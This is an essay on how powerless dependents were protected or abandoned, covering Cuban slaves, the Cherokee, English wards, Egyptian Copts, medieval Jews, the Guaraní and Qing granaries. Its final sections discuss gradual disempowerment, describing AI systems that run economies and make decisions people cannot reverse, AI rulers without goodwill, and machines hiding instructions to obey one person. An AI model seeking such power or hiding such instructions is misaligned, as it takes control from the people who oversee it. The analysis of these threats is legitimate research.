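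Slaves went to court over their freedom. Of 24 appeals from Havana between 1668 and 1698, owners brought 14 because a lower court had ruled for the slave. Slaves also sued to enforce owners' promises of freedom. *Manumission by grace* was a gift of liberty, usually a reward for loyalty. *Affective Debts* (2017) examines thirty nineteenth-century suits in which slaves argued that an owner's spoken promise of such a gift was a contract. A court that accepted this argument could enforce the promise.

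#### How many people used the right

*Coartados*, slaves who had paid part of their price, made up 13 per cent of the slaves sold in Cuba between 1790 and 1880, according to a study that de la Fuente cites. Their share of all slaves may have been lower, because many coartados changed owners to get closer to freedom and so probably appear in sales records more often than other slaves. Only some finished paying.

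Most coartados lived in towns, where slaves could find paid work, keep part of what they earned and walk to an official's office. Only about a fifth of Cuban slaves lived in towns in the mid-nineteenth century. Plantation slaves had the same legal right but few ways to earn money or reach a court, so for them s was close to zero.

Town slaves also depended on an official called the *síndico*, who represented them in disputes with owners. *El canal administrativo de los conflictos entre esclavos y amos* (Varella 2011) describes a case in which this protection failed. In 1864 Valentina, a sickly young woman whose owner rented her out, offered 50 pesos as a first payment. She had recently cost 600 pesos, but the assessors valued her at 950. Another síndico concluded that the owner had bribed both assessors, including the one who was supposed to act for her. Valentina gave up her claim because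 the price was so high. The University Press of Florida's summary of *Wage-Earning Slaves* (2020), by Varella and Manuel Barcia, adds that owners grew less tolerant of coartación and often ignored the rules.

Louisiana is a rough test of whether the law itself made a difference. France ruled the colony until Spain took over in the 1760s, when free people made up 3.5 per cent of its Black population. After four decades of Spanish rule, they made up 12 per cent. The United States bought Louisiana in 1803, and local planters, who could now make their own laws, soon abolished or sharply restricted slaves' rights to buy their freedom and to complain of cruelty. Plantation slavery existed under all three governments. The rise under Spain had other causes too. Some owners freed children they had fathered with enslaved women, although owners had presumably fathered such children under French rule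 as well.

These courts were better at helping slaves gain their freedom than at making slavery less violent. The 1842 regulation also let slaves change owners if they were physically abused, but de la Fuente concludes that the law never effectively protected them from abuse. One likely reason is that a price is easier to prove than a beating on a remote estate. An owner who lost a freedom case also received the slave's price, so he had less to gain from resisting the judgment than an owner who wanted to keep his power to punish.

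### Native American nations before the Supreme Court

The Spanish crown wanted to restrain its colonists, but the United States federal government in the 1830s shared the goal of the people the Cherokee were trying to sue.

The Cherokee governed themselves on land inside Georgia that federal treaties guaranteed to them. In the late 1820s Georgia extended its laws over this land, declared Cherokee laws void and barred Cherokees from testifying against white people in most cases. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which allowed President Andrew Jackson to negotiate the removal of eastern nations to land west of the Mississippi.

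The Cherokee asked the Supreme Court to stop Georgia from enforcing its laws in their territory. The Constitution lets the Court hear disputes between a state and a foreign nation, but in *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831) Chief Justice John Marshall held that the Cherokee were a "domestic dependent nation" whose relation to the United States resembled that of a ward to a guardian. The Court therefore had no jurisdiction and did not decide whether Georgia's laws were valid. Marshall also doubted that judges could control a state government in this way. A few months earlier he had ordered Georgia to answer an appeal by George Tassel, a Cherokee convicted of murder, and the state had hanged Tassel before the Court could hear it. If the justices expected Georgia to defy them again, they had a reason to find that they lacked jurisdiction.

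#### A victory that Georgia ignored

Georgia sentenced Samuel Worcester, a missionary from New England, to four years' hard labour for living among the Cherokee without a state licence. Because he was a citizen convicted under a state law, he could appeal, and the Supreme Court now had to decide whether Georgia's laws applied on Cherokee land. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) it ruled that they had no force there and that his conviction was void.

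Georgia kept Worcester in prison. The Court had adjourned for the year before it could take further steps, and enforcing any order against a defiant state would have depended on federal marshals and troops, whom Jackson commanded. The remark "John Marshall has made his decision; now let him enforce it" is probably a later invention, but Jackson did write to a friend that the decision was stillborn. Jackson did not have to disobey the Court, because it had not ordered him to act.

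Jackson did not coerce Georgia, more because he didn't want to than because he couldn't. That winter South Carolina refused to collect federal tariffs, and he asked Congress for power to use the army against it. His allies did not want Georgia to join South Carolina, so they pressed Georgia's governor to settle the dispute over the missionaries. Worcester dropped his case and left prison in January 1833. The Cherokee got nothing from the settlement. In 1835 a small group of them signed a treaty giving up the land, over the protests of the elected chief and most of the nation. In 1838 soldiers forced some 16,000 people out of their homes. By a common estimate, 4,000 died in the camps and on the way west.

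In the deterrence condition, the Cherokee had s and a favourable ruling, but w was zero because nobody enforced the ruling. But twentieth-century courts relied on it to limit states' power over reservations, after the federal government had stopped trying to abolish the reservations.

#### When the guardian makes the law

Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, challenged the federal government. Under an 1867 treaty, nobody could take land from the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache reservation in present-day Oklahoma without the consent of three-quarters of the adult men. In 1892 federal commissioners collected signatures for a sale. Many signers said that interpreters had misled them, and the signatures fell short of three-quarters, but Congress approved a version of the agreement in 1900.

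The Supreme Court ruled against Lone Wolf in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903). It held that Congress could break treaties with Indian nations, and it presumed that Congress had acted in good faith toward its wards. Settlers had moved onto the land in 1901, so a ruling for Lone Wolf would have meant asking the government to evict thousands of voters on behalf of people who mostly could not vote. No document proves that this influenced the judges, and the legal doctrine had been developing for decades. Still, the Court used guardianship to excuse the government from supervision, when the same idea might have justified supervising it strictly.

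#### The missing accounts

From 1887 the US federal government divided many reservations into individual plots and held them in trust. It leased the land for grazing, logging and oil drilling, and was supposed to pay the income into the owners' accounts. For more than a century it kept such poor records that it could not say how much it owed. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a Blackfeet banker from Montana, sued on behalf of hundreds of thousands of account holders. She could rely on a 1994 law in which Congress had confirmed the government's duty to account for the money.

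The trial judge ruled that the government had failed in its duty as trustee, and in 1999 he held two cabinet secretaries in contempt for not producing records. Unlike Georgia in 1832, officials answered the court, though slowly, and appealed many of its orders. But the court could not obtain the missing accounts because they did not exist. After thirteen years the two sides agreed on a $3.4 billion settlement, which needed Congress's approval and received it in 2010. About $1.5 billion was for account holders, and most of the rest was to buy small shares of divided land. Most recipients got between $1,000 and $2,000, and the payments began in late 2012, a year after Cobell's death.

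Besides the rise of the courts, enforcement was easier here than in 1832 because Native Americans had become citizens and voters, and because the government could pay the claim without giving anyone's land back. But it paid far less than Cobell's lawyers had estimated it owed, and the money came from taxpayers rather than from the officials who had lost the records.

### Selling wards in England

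Marshall compared the Cherokee to wards on the assumption that a guardian looks after a ward's interests, but English kings had used guardianship mainly to raise money.

In medieval England, some landowners held their estates from the king in return for service as knights. An heir who was still a child could not fight, so the king took the income from the land until the heir came of age. He also took custody of the child and chose whom the child would marry. By the sixteenth century the king no longer raised his armies this way, but he kept these rights. Henry VIII set up the Court of Wards in 1540 to get more money from them.

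The court sold wardships, often to courtiers. A buyer could marry the ward to his own son or daughter, or sell the marriage to another family. A mother who wanted to keep her child might have to bid against strangers. Wards who refused a suitable match owed their guardian its value. The young Earl of Southampton reportedly had to pay £5,000 in the 1590s for refusing to marry a granddaughter of his guardian, Lord Burghley.

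The law gave wards some protection. Magna Carta had forbidden guardians to ruin an heir's estate, and a ward's friends could complain about a guardian who cut down the woods or let the houses decay. But these complaints went to the Court of Wards, whose officials lived on fees and gifts from the people who bought wardships from it. Burghley, its master for 37 years, received over £3,000 from eleven wardships near the end of his life, about three times as much as the queen did. Some guardians were still conscientious, and Burghley gave the wards in his own household an excellent education.

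Revenue mattered more as the crown grew poorer. Charles I, who governed without Parliament for eleven years from 1629, raised much more from wardship than his father had. Parliament had no control over this income, so landowners could not refuse the government the money it took from their orphaned children.

Wards eventually had the power to end wardship, because they grew up, inherited their estates and sat in Parliament. Most members could expect that if they died young, a child of theirs would become a ward. In 1610 Parliament offered James I £200,000 a year to give up wardship and some other rights, but the negotiations failed. Parliament abolished the Court of Wards in 1646, during the civil war, and confirmed the abolition when Charles II returned in 1660. It compensated him with a tax on beer, cider and other drinks, which fell mostly on people who had never owned enough land for their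 children to become wards.

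## Beliefs that bound the ruler

English kings owed their wards care but sold the wardships when they needed money. Other rulers gave up money for dependents whom their religion told them to protect. Such a belief could protect people who have nothing to offer and no court to turn to, if it really binds the ruler.

A ruler may hold such a belief sincerely, so that acting against it would trouble him even if nobody found out. In the care model, this adds to his goodwill. He may only profess the belief, because his soldiers, clergy or subjects would turn against a ruler who openly violated it. Or he may not share it but obey because someone else enforces it, such as a pope who can excommunicate him. A sincere belief may die with the ruler who held it. A professed one protects dependents only while his supporters care about the dependents and can see how he treats them. An enforced one protects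 them only as far as the enforcer can punish him.

It is hard to tell what a ruler believes when treating people well also benefits him. His actions are better evidence when his beliefs and interests conflict. Slaveholders in the American South often described themselves as fathers to their slaves, but the claim seldom required them to give anything up, and it helped them defend slavery.

### The poll tax on Christians and Jews

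Arab armies conquered Egypt, a mostly Coptic Christian country, in 641. Islamic law let Christians and Jews keep their lives, property and worship if they accepted Muslim rule and paid a yearly poll tax on free adult men. Lawyers later restricted both groups' dress, weapons and new churches, but rulers enforced these restrictions unevenly. Muslims did not pay the poll tax, so the treasury lost money whenever a Christian converted. This gave rulers who wanted revenue a reason to leave Christians alone.

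The tax also makes it possible to separate a ruler's religious motives from his financial ones. In a hypothetical district of 100 Christian men, the most that each would pay to remain Christian is spread evenly between 0 and 100 coins. If the tax is 50, half convert and the rest pay 2,500 in total, the most the ruler can collect. If the tax is 60, only 40 remain Christian and he collects 2,400. A ruler who cares only about money therefore sets the tax at 50, while one willing to give up 20 coins of revenue for each conversion sets it at 60.

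Saleh and Tirole (2021), in *Taxing Identity*, compared pious caliphs with others who ruled Egypt between 641 and 1170. They counted a caliph as pious if Muslim chronicles did not describe him as a drinker, and used Coptic chronicles to identify tax rises and waves of conversion. Among 65 caliphs, the pious ones were 29 per cent more likely to raise the poll tax and 26 per cent more likely to set off conversions. Umar II, one of the pious caliphs, reportedly answered worries about lost revenue by saying that "Muhammad was sent as a prophet and not as a tax collector."

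Local officials differed in the same way. In districts where Arab tribes settled, Arabs were more likely to replace Coptic tax officials. Poll tax payments there were 27 per cent higher on average, and by about 1200 only 14 per cent of villages had a church or monastery, compared with 22 per cent elsewhere. Yet these districts seem to have raised less money. In 1375 their villages yielded 21 per cent less tax per unit of land than others in the same region. If Arab officials had simply been stricter collectors, they should have raised more.

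The evidence on tax rates is thin because poll tax records survive from only 4 of the 42 districts, and the land figures date from two centuries after the period studied. A reputation for sobriety is also a rough measure of faith. But the results for caliphs and local officials agree, even though they come from different sources.

Pious caliphs seem to have given up revenue for their religion, which suggests that they held it sincerely. As Muslims, they were meant to protect Christians but also to hope for their conversion, and the sincere believers were probably harder on Christians than rulers who mainly wanted their money. The poor suffered most. Saleh, in *On the Road to Heaven*, finds that the poll tax led poorer Copts to convert, so that Copts became a smaller and better-off minority. By 1200 only about 16 per cent of Egyptians were not Muslims. *Peasants into Muslims* reports a similar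 pattern in Ottoman Bosnia, where poorer villages were more likely to convert between 1468 and 1604.

#### New rulers and new readings

A single harsh caliph could do lasting damage, because Islamic law punished converts who returned to Christianity with death. Suppose a caliph who cares only about money succeeds the one who set the tax at 60. The 40 remaining Christians would all pay at least 60. If he cut the tax to 50, no converts could return, and his revenue would fall from 2,400 to 2,000, so he keeps the tax at 60. In Saleh and Tirole's model, the tax therefore depends on the most zealous ruler so far, even under a milder successor.

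Rulers could also change what the religion required. Some conquered peoples had surrendered under treaties that limited their land tax. Around 750, jurists denied that most of the conquered territories, including Egypt, had ever had such treaties, which freed the caliphs from the limits. The caliphs also began to charge Muslims the higher land tax that Christians paid, although a saying of Muhammad capped Muslims' land tax at a tenth of the harvest. Saleh and Tirole argue that the caliphs waited a century to do this, until revolt had become less likely. Converts had already given up their old religion, so they had less to gain from driving the rulers out.

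The Almohads, a Muslim reform movement that took over Morocco and much of Spain in the 1140s, ended the protected status of Christians and Jews. They did this even though it meant losing the poll tax. The family of the Jewish philosopher Maimonides left Córdoba and eventually settled in Egypt, where Muslim rulers still followed the older rules.

In Egypt, persecution of Christians was rare under the caliphs and became more common under the Mamluks, former slave soldiers who seized power in 1250. Saleh and Tirole think this was probably because the Mamluks had a weak claim to rule and wanted to look pious. If so, their need to show their faith made them more dangerous to Christians, because the supporters they wanted to impress approved of harsh treatment.

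### Why popes kept reissuing the same bull

My Jewish Learning's *The Church and the Jews* explains that Augustine's doctrine gave popes a basis for protecting Jews when necessary. Augustine had taught that the Jews were wicked, but that God wanted them to survive because their dispersion was evidence for Christianity.

Around 1120, after crusaders massacred Jews in the Rhineland, Pope Calixtus II issued *Sicut Judeis*, a bull (a formal papal letter). According to the encyclopedia entry *Bulls, Papal*, he modelled it on a letter Gregory I sent to the bishop of Palermo in 598. It forbade Christians to kill Jews, baptise them by force or damage their synagogues and cemeteries. The University of Texas's *Papal Protection of the Jews* notes that popes repeated this bull more often than any other letter about Jews.

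Popes kept reissuing the bull partly because a new pope did not have to honour his predecessor's favours, so Jewish communities asked each one to renew it. Jewish Virtual Library's *Jewish-Christian Relations* includes a translation of a thirteenth-century version in which the pope names six predecessors whose example he is following. Popes also added answers to new dangers, such as the accusation of ritual murder, though they would have had less to add if Christians had obeyed the earlier versions.

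#### Who obeyed

The threat of excommunication worked best on people who depended on the Church. In 1146, a monk named Radulf urged crusaders in the Rhineland to kill Jews. Bernard of Clairvaux, the most influential churchman of the time, wrote letters against him, then travelled to Mainz and ordered him back to his monastery. Radulf obeyed because a monk who defied Bernard had nowhere to go. Some Jews had already died, but there was no massacre on the scale of 1096.

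Town councils had less to fear. In 1348 Pope Clement VI argued that Jews could not be causing the plague, since it was killing them too and had struck places where no Jews lived. Most of the persecutions that Jedwab and colleagues counted came after he said this. More towns might have killed their Jews if he had kept silent, but he clearly could not stop a frightened town far away. Jews were safe in Avignon, where he lived and had his own officials.

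According to an assessment on another University of Texas page, the bull helped Jews greatly while popes dominated the Church and had influence over kings, though it never stopped all persecution. It helped less as that influence declined. The bull did not expressly forbid rulers to expel Jews, so kings who expelled them could claim to have obeyed it.

#### How popes reinterpreted their own rule

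Popes also made life harder for Jews. The bull said Jews should keep living by their established customs, but in 1215 a Church council under Innocent III ordered them to wear distinctive clothing. Innocent IV rejected the accusation of ritual murder yet also ordered the Talmud burned, according to the Jewish Encyclopedia's *Popes, The*. Over the next two centuries, popes warned against violence but also threatened princes who let Jews ignore Church law.

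In 1555 Paul IV confined the Jews of Rome to a ghetto and barred them from most trades. He could justify this with the same doctrine of Augustine's that his predecessors had used to protect them, because Augustine had wanted Jews to survive but not to prosper. In 1569 Pius V expelled them from his Italian territories except for Rome and Ancona, a port where they were useful in trade with the Ottoman Empire. The Jews of Rome, whom popes ruled directly for centuries, never suffered a general expulsion. In Rome the doctrine protected their lives fairly well but gave them little claim to a decent living.

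### The Guaraní before and after the Jesuits

In the missions of South America, the rulers whose beliefs led them to protect their dependents lived among them. From 1609 Jesuit priests gathered Guaraní farmers into mission towns near the present borders of Paraguay, Argentina and Brazil. The priests wanted to convert the Guaraní to Christianity, which required keeping them alive and away from Spanish settlers who demanded their labour. Two priests typically ran a town of several thousand people with the help of Guaraní leaders. They stored food in common, cared for widows and orphans, and punished disobedience with the whip.

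Slave raiders from São Paulo in Portuguese Brazil attacked the early missions and carried off tens of thousands of people. The Jesuits moved the survivors and persuaded the Spanish crown to let the Guaraní have firearms, which colonists opposed. In 1641 a Guaraní force defeated a large raiding party at Mbororé. *The Missions of Paraguay* (Livi-Bacci and Maeder, 2004) reports that the missions' population grew from 40,000 in the early 1640s to more than 140,000 in the early 1730s. It grew despite high mortality, while Indigenous populations in many other Spanish missions were shrinking.

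For over a century, the Jesuits' religious aims and the Spanish crown's military interest both favoured protecting the Guaraní in the missions. The Guaraní gave the crown thousands of soldiers on a frontier it could not otherwise afford to defend, and they fought for Spain against the Portuguese several times.

In 1750 Spain agreed to give Portugal the land of seven Guaraní missions, home to nearly 30,000 people, in exchange for Colonia, a port that Portuguese smugglers used. The Jesuits' superiors in Europe told the missionaries to make the Guaraní leave. Some priests protested or delayed, but they had sworn obedience, and the Jesuit order did not defy the king. Many Guaraní refused to go, and in 1756 a joint Spanish and Portuguese army killed about 1,500 of them at Caiboaté. Spain cancelled the treaty in 1761, mainly because it no longer wanted the exchange. The crown had protected the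 Guaraní as long as they helped it hold the frontier, but it fought them when they resisted moving it.

#### After the expulsion

Charles III expelled the Jesuits from all Spanish territories in 1767, more because of politics in Europe than because of the missions. The priests' removal therefore looks like a good test of how much their beliefs had mattered. Jackson, a historian of the missions, reports that the population of the thirty missions fell by almost half, from 88,796 in 1767 to 45,637 in 1801.

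The governor in Buenos Aires replaced the Jesuits with civilian administrators to run the work and trade and friars from other orders to run the churches. The two groups often quarrelled over who was in charge. Officials promised the Guaraní more freedom than the Jesuits had allowed, but the administrators still made them work for the community and sent goods to market to cover the missions' growing debts. An administrator expected to stay for only a few years, so he had little reason to preserve the cattle herds for his successors. In McGuire and Olson's terms, he had a less encompassing stake than an order that planned to stay forever.

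The population figures should be read with care because the missions had also shrunk under the Jesuits. The population peaked in 1732, then fell by almost half within a decade as epidemics, hunger and flight followed one another. It had partly recovered by 1767, and mission populations had also recovered from earlier epidemics. But after the expulsion the population kept falling, partly because of smallpox.

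Many of the missing Guaraní had left rather than died. Jackson reports that Livi-Bacci and Maeder suggest departures were the main cause of the decline. Some people went to ranches, where they earned wages, and others to Buenos Aires or Montevideo. Their departure suggests that life in the missions had become worse, but also that leaving had become easier. Those who found work may have become freer even as the missions' old system of provision collapsed.

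Along with their beliefs, the expelled Jesuits took decades of experience, knowledge of the Guaraní language and a trading network that sold the missions' tea and cloth. Spain also needed the Guaraní militia less after it captured Colonia in 1777. The case shows that good treatment depended heavily on the people who ran the missions, but it cannot show how much of this was due to their faith and how much to their skill.

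### Feeding the people in Qing China

The Qing emperors, who ruled China from 1644 to 1912, inherited a doctrine that a ruler must feed his people. The philosopher Mencius told a king in the fourth century BC that a ruler who blames the harvest when people starve is like a killer who blames his weapon. Other classical texts gave a more practical warning that hungry people would ignore the ruler's orders. *Nourish the People* (Will and Wong 1991) therefore describes grain storage as political self-interest rather than selfless charity.

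#### How the granaries worked

Each county was supposed to have an "ever-normal" granary. In spring, when the last harvest was running out, officials sold some of its grain below the market price, lent some and sometimes gave some away. In autumn they collected the loans and bought new grain while it was cheap. Many counties were to sell about 30 per cent of their stock each year so that it would not rot. From the 1720s several provinces also began to store unhusked grain, which kept longer. Smaller community granaries in the countryside lent grain to farmers at 10 per cent interest.

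At first the government filled the granaries largely through contributions, often by granting academic degrees to people who gave grain. Later it relied more on provincial funds and on tax grain that would otherwise have gone to Beijing. By the middle of the eighteenth century the granaries held about 30 million *shi* (a *shi* is roughly 100 litres). At the ration officials used in Shandong, 0.3 *shi* a month, this would have fed 50 million adults for two months. Recorded stocks passed 45 million *shi* in the 1790s, but Will and Wong doubt that actual stocks were ever that high.

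In 1751 officials in Hunan distributed about 736,000 *shi* of grain, enough to feed 1.2 million adults for two months. Will and Wong estimate that in years of large distributions the granaries could have fed about 5 per cent of a province's people for two months, even if half the recorded grain was missing. The granaries also sold grain, which lowered prices for everyone else. The system cost perhaps 0.5 to 2 per cent of the state's revenue, so the duty was fairly cheap to honour.

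#### Belief, fear and money

Will and Wong think some officials believed in the granaries, while others probably worked hard at them because they feared punishment. The Yongzheng emperor, who ruled from 1723 to 1735, read officials' reports closely and berated those who failed. An official who cared nothing for the poor could still feed them because his emperor enforced the doctrine.

Emperors had reason to fear hunger, and the wish to keep their throne could have been enough to make them build granaries. Wang, Miao and He (2015), in *Did Civilian Granaries Affect Social Stability?*, studied 17 provinces between 1817 and 1856 and found that larger grain stocks reduced unrest. *Elite or State* finds that high grain prices commonly led to conflict in the eighteenth century, but not in the North, where state granaries did most to relieve shortages, or in the Lower Yangzi, where local elites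 did more.

Fear alone does not fully explain this protection. European kings feared bread riots too, but Hao and Liu (2020), in *Taxation, fiscal capacity and credible commitment in eighteenth-century China*, observe that famine relief in Europe remained inadequate until the late nineteenth century. Some Qing officials also planned more relief than fear required. In 1738 Governor-General Nasutu proposed that the registered poor should be able to get grain even after excellent harvests, up to about a week's food for a family, although they were unlikely to overthrow the dynasty in a year of plenty.

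Money mattered at least as much as either motive. Before 1723 the Qing state professed a duty to feed people but gave relief much less often than disasters struck. County officials lived on unofficial surtaxes and kept much of the money. The Yongzheng emperor made these surtaxes official and sent them to the provincial treasuries, where governors could spend about 1.8 million taels of silver a year on irregular needs such as famine relief.

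Provinces adopted the reform at different times, so Hao and Liu could compare those that had adopted it with those that had not yet done so. In extreme droughts and floods, the reform added about one act of relief per prefecture, a large increase. Relief had not been rising beforehand in the provinces that adopted it, and the result held when they allowed for closer supervision of officials. The doctrine was the same before and after the reform, so belief seems to have produced little relief until officials had money to act on it.

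The gain did not last. Under the next emperor, Qianlong, the central government began to take the provincial funds for its own projects, and governors cut spending on relief. No institution could hold an emperor to his predecessor's arrangement, even though both emperors professed the same duty.

#### Why the granaries declined

Will and Wong find that the granaries began to decline before the state went bankrupt, so bankruptcy alone does not explain their failure. By the 1760s some officials were arguing that the state should intervene less. They worried that buying grain for the granaries raised prices, and some thought it better to give people silver, because high prices would attract merchants with grain to sell. Silver was also much easier to store than grain. These officials could say that they were still feeding the people by other means.

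Governors who expected help from Beijing also had less reason to fill their own granaries. Shiue (2004), in *Local Granaries and Central Government Disaster Relief*, found that provinces that more often received relief from the central government held less grain. In the last decades of the century, the emperor's favourite, Heshen, dominated the government, and Will and Wong suspect that an official's career came to depend more on his connections than on his work. If so, officials who did not believe in the granaries were under less pressure to maintain them.

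War then used up much of the grain. By 1804, after the White Lotus Rebellion, Hubei's granaries were more than a million *shi* short, and forty years later the shortage was larger. Officials elsewhere kept trying to restock, sometimes successfully. In 1828 Anhui planned to buy 680,000 *shi* over several years, but it had bought only about 143,000 by 1834. Will and Wong attribute the shortfall to poor harvests and high prices, since the province had set aside the money.

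In the 1850s the Taiping and other rebellions forced the Qing government to choose between feeding soldiers and feeding civilians. It gave most of the remaining grain to the army and did not rebuild the national granary system after it won. When drought struck northern China between 1876 and 1879, the court cut taxes and sent some grain and silver, but it was also paying for a war in Xinjiang and for coastal defences. Officials still spoke of their duty to feed the people, but between 9 and 13 million people died.

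## Whether any mechanism would survive in AI-run systems

An AI-run system, in which AI systems do most of the work and make most of the decisions, might not need any people. Protectors in the earlier cases always needed some people, even if they had no use for their dependents. When the Qing government could no longer feed everyone, it fed its soldiers first. Kuwait's rulers need police officers and foreign workers, and pensioners live among the workers who pay for them.

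### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and five co-authors set out this worry in detail in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They start by observing that economies and states serve people's interests fairly well, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because economies and states cannot run without people.

In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Companies sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. States also need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to build schools. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so even a dictator needs some people's support.

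AI could remove this need. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and workers moved to other work. AI may in time do almost any mental work better and more cheaply than people, including the work they would otherwise move to. A company that kept people in charge would then lose business to one that did not, and a state would face similar pressure from its rivals.

Votes and strikes would weaken as well. Strikes would put no pressure on employers who didn't need the strikers' work. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft laws and even to explain them, and the police could use AI to stop protests before they grew. Sharing out the profits of AI would help people live, but it would make them dependent on the state for income as the state stopped needing their taxes.

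People could lose power without any plot or disobedient AI if companies and governments follow their own interests. Those who lose economic power then find it harder to defend their political power. They might end up comfortable but without influence, which *Gradual Disempowerment* calls relative disempowerment, or struggling to afford food and energy, which it calls absolute disempowerment.

The cotton South and the Highlands support the claim that protectors behave differently once they no longer need the people they protect. They give less support to the claim that those people's votes weaken too, because Black southerners gained secure voting rights in 1965, just when planters had stopped needing most of them. But Black southerners had allies in the North and in Washington, whereas the argument about AI concerns a time when those allies' work would have lost its value too.

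The related idea of an "intelligence curse" focuses on the people in power. It is named after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to end up with bad governments. A government or company that got its income from AI would have little reason to invest in people's schooling or health. Talented newcomers would also find it harder to overtake the rich, because talent would be cheap and capital would not. In this account a small group of people may stay in control, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* allows that everyone may lose it.

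Democracy may also depend on valuable labour. Nearly all states were autocracies until about two centuries ago. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, industry helped change this because factories are harder to divide up than land, so the rich had less to fear from poor voters. Crowded cities and mass armies also made it more dangerous to refuse the poor's demands. Automation could reverse both changes, because owners would have more to lose from voters who lived on welfare, and machines could put down a revolt. In the model of threatened elites, if the chance that people can revolt in any year falls to zero, the elite never has to offer them anything.

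That theory is hard to test, and the long record of autocracy comes almost entirely from farming societies. It also tries to explain why elites grant the vote, and taking the vote away from people who have had it for generations may be harder than refusing to grant it.

For now, economies need a great deal of human work. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, note that AI systems can complete software tasks that take experts nearly five hours. Newer models have gone well beyond that, and METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that its tests cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. These figures are for self-contained computer tasks that a model completes about half the time. They are weak evidence about nursing or plumbing, or about whether a company could dismiss all its engineers.

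### Who would be in charge

In one kind of AI-run system, a government or a few owners still give the orders and AI systems carry them out, so most people depend on a small human group. In the other kind, AI systems make decisions that no person can reverse, and the former owners are dependents like everyone else.

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts the second kind will come about, because he expects people to own AI systems and therefore control them. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, replies that many owners will give up control, because an owner who checks every decision will lose to one who lets the system act alone. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a similar point in a 2025 interview with Wilbin, saying that kings once had absolute power but ended up as figureheads.

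Shareholders already leave most decisions to managers, but they can still dismiss a manager who robs them because the courts and police will enforce the dismissal. Owners of AI would stay in charge only as long as they could count on similar enforcement.

### A wage that nobody can live on

People might still have jobs even if AI systems could do everything better. Chips and energy are limited, so their owners would use them for the most valuable work first and might pay people to do some of the rest. This is an example of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

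Comparative advantage guarantees a gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee a wage that a worker can live on. Suppose an AI system needs two hours on a chip to match an hour of a person's work, and an hour on a chip costs 10. An employer will pay the person at most 20 an hour. If better software cuts the chip time to three minutes while the price of an hour on a chip rises to 40, the employer will pay at most 2. A worker whose food, shelter and energy cost 3 for each hour she works can't live on that wage.

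She may not get even that. Duvenaud told Wilbin that people may be too slow and unreliable for employers to involve them in high-speed machine production. In the example, if supervising the worker and correcting her mistakes costs more than 2 an hour, nobody will hire her at any wage.

If people rule, some of them may still pay for human company or human art, much as people kept horses for pleasure. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an essay on AI and economic power, describes a bleaker possibility in which 10,000 owners trade their machines' products with one another and leave everyone else to provide for themselves. A commenter on the essay points out that the owners would also need to control the natural resources, since the others could otherwise build their own AI.

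AI rulers would have even fewer reasons to employ people. The essay suggests that AI systems might need a steady supply of human judgments to keep their values close to ours. Supplying these judgments could give people some work, but only as long as the systems, or whoever controlled them, aimed to keep those values close.

If people's labour were no longer useful, they would not be in danger of being forced to work. Landlords tied serfs to the land because they wanted the serfs' labour, and in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model an employer gains nothing by coercing people whose work is worthless. People in an AI-run system might therefore be free to leave but have nowhere to go.

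### What care would cost in a rich economy

People may not need to be useful to be protected if caring for them becomes very cheap. AI could lower the cost of medicine, building and farming. In the care model, a protector with only slight goodwill might then keep everyone alive.

Duvenaud expects a long initial period in which people live in luxury while the machine economy grows around them. He places the danger later, when the economy has doubled so many times that land or energy becomes scarce and people have to compete with machines for it. Slight goodwill toward people might then no longer be enough to protect them.

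Growth could also make a rising cost easier to bear. Suppose keeping everyone alive takes a tenth of an economy's output. If output grows a hundredfold while the cost of care grows tenfold, care takes only a hundredth. A protector who cared about people at all would hardly notice the expense, but one who cared only about growth would still want to save it. Duvenaud concedes to Wiblin that keeping people alive may be very cheap and that they might go on collecting a small income forever.

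The fact that care takes few resources therefore makes rulers' goodwill more effective, but doesn't create goodwill. This fact is most reassuring if the rulers are human, since most human rulers have at least some feeling for other people. An AI ruler would need to have acquired that feeling, most likely from its training.

### Rivals who want chips instead of people

Rulers competed for Jewish merchants because the merchants brought in money. In an AI-run economy, rulers would compete for chips, power stations and the land to put them on. An unemployed family would only cost a new protector money, and other countries might refuse to take such families in, as most delegates at the 1938 Évian Conference declined to take in more refugees who had lost their savings.

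Competition could even make rulers harsher. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites a study by MacInnes and colleagues, *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), which argues that states adopt whatever makes them competitive, whether or not it benefits their people. Duvenaud imagines a country where 30 or 40 per cent of people have no work and plenty of time to block roads. Its government would find protest much harder to tolerate than governments do now, and would no longer need people to move about freely for work. He expects such governments to restrict civil liberties. They might also pay people to stay at home, as Gulf rulers did in 2011, if they still feared the public enough.

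People with property would still have somewhere to go, since a small country might offer them safety and low taxes, much as Livorno courted rich merchants. If AI systems ruled everywhere, these people could leave only if another system had a use for their wealth and could not simply take it.

Rivalry between AI systems might protect people. Another commenter on *The benevolence of the butcher* compares humanity to a king whose stronger subjects leave him on the throne because they fear a war over the succession. If many AI systems were trying to avoid fighting each other, they might all prefer to leave people in charge. But rivals can also agree to divide a weak king's property. In Frankfurt in 1349, rival claims on the city's Jews led to a bargain that left them unprotected.

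### Who could still punish a ruler

A leader with an army of machines would need few supporters, so he would have little reason to give them power over him, as leaders do in Myerson's model. The soldiers and officials who might have refused a cruel order would lose their influence at the same time as everyone else.

In the discussion of *The benevolence of the butcher*, one commenter argues that a coup today requires many people to keep a secret, whereas AI soldiers would never inform on their commander. Another replies that reliable machines could strengthen lawful authority, because a parliament could have an army built to obey only orders given through the proper channels. Such an army would ignore a general who tried to seize power.

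Both commenters could be right, depending on who designs the machines and whether anyone else can check the design. The more hopeful commenter admits that AI systems are harder for armies to inspect than ordinary weapons. A hidden instruction to obey one person could defeat every formal safeguard.

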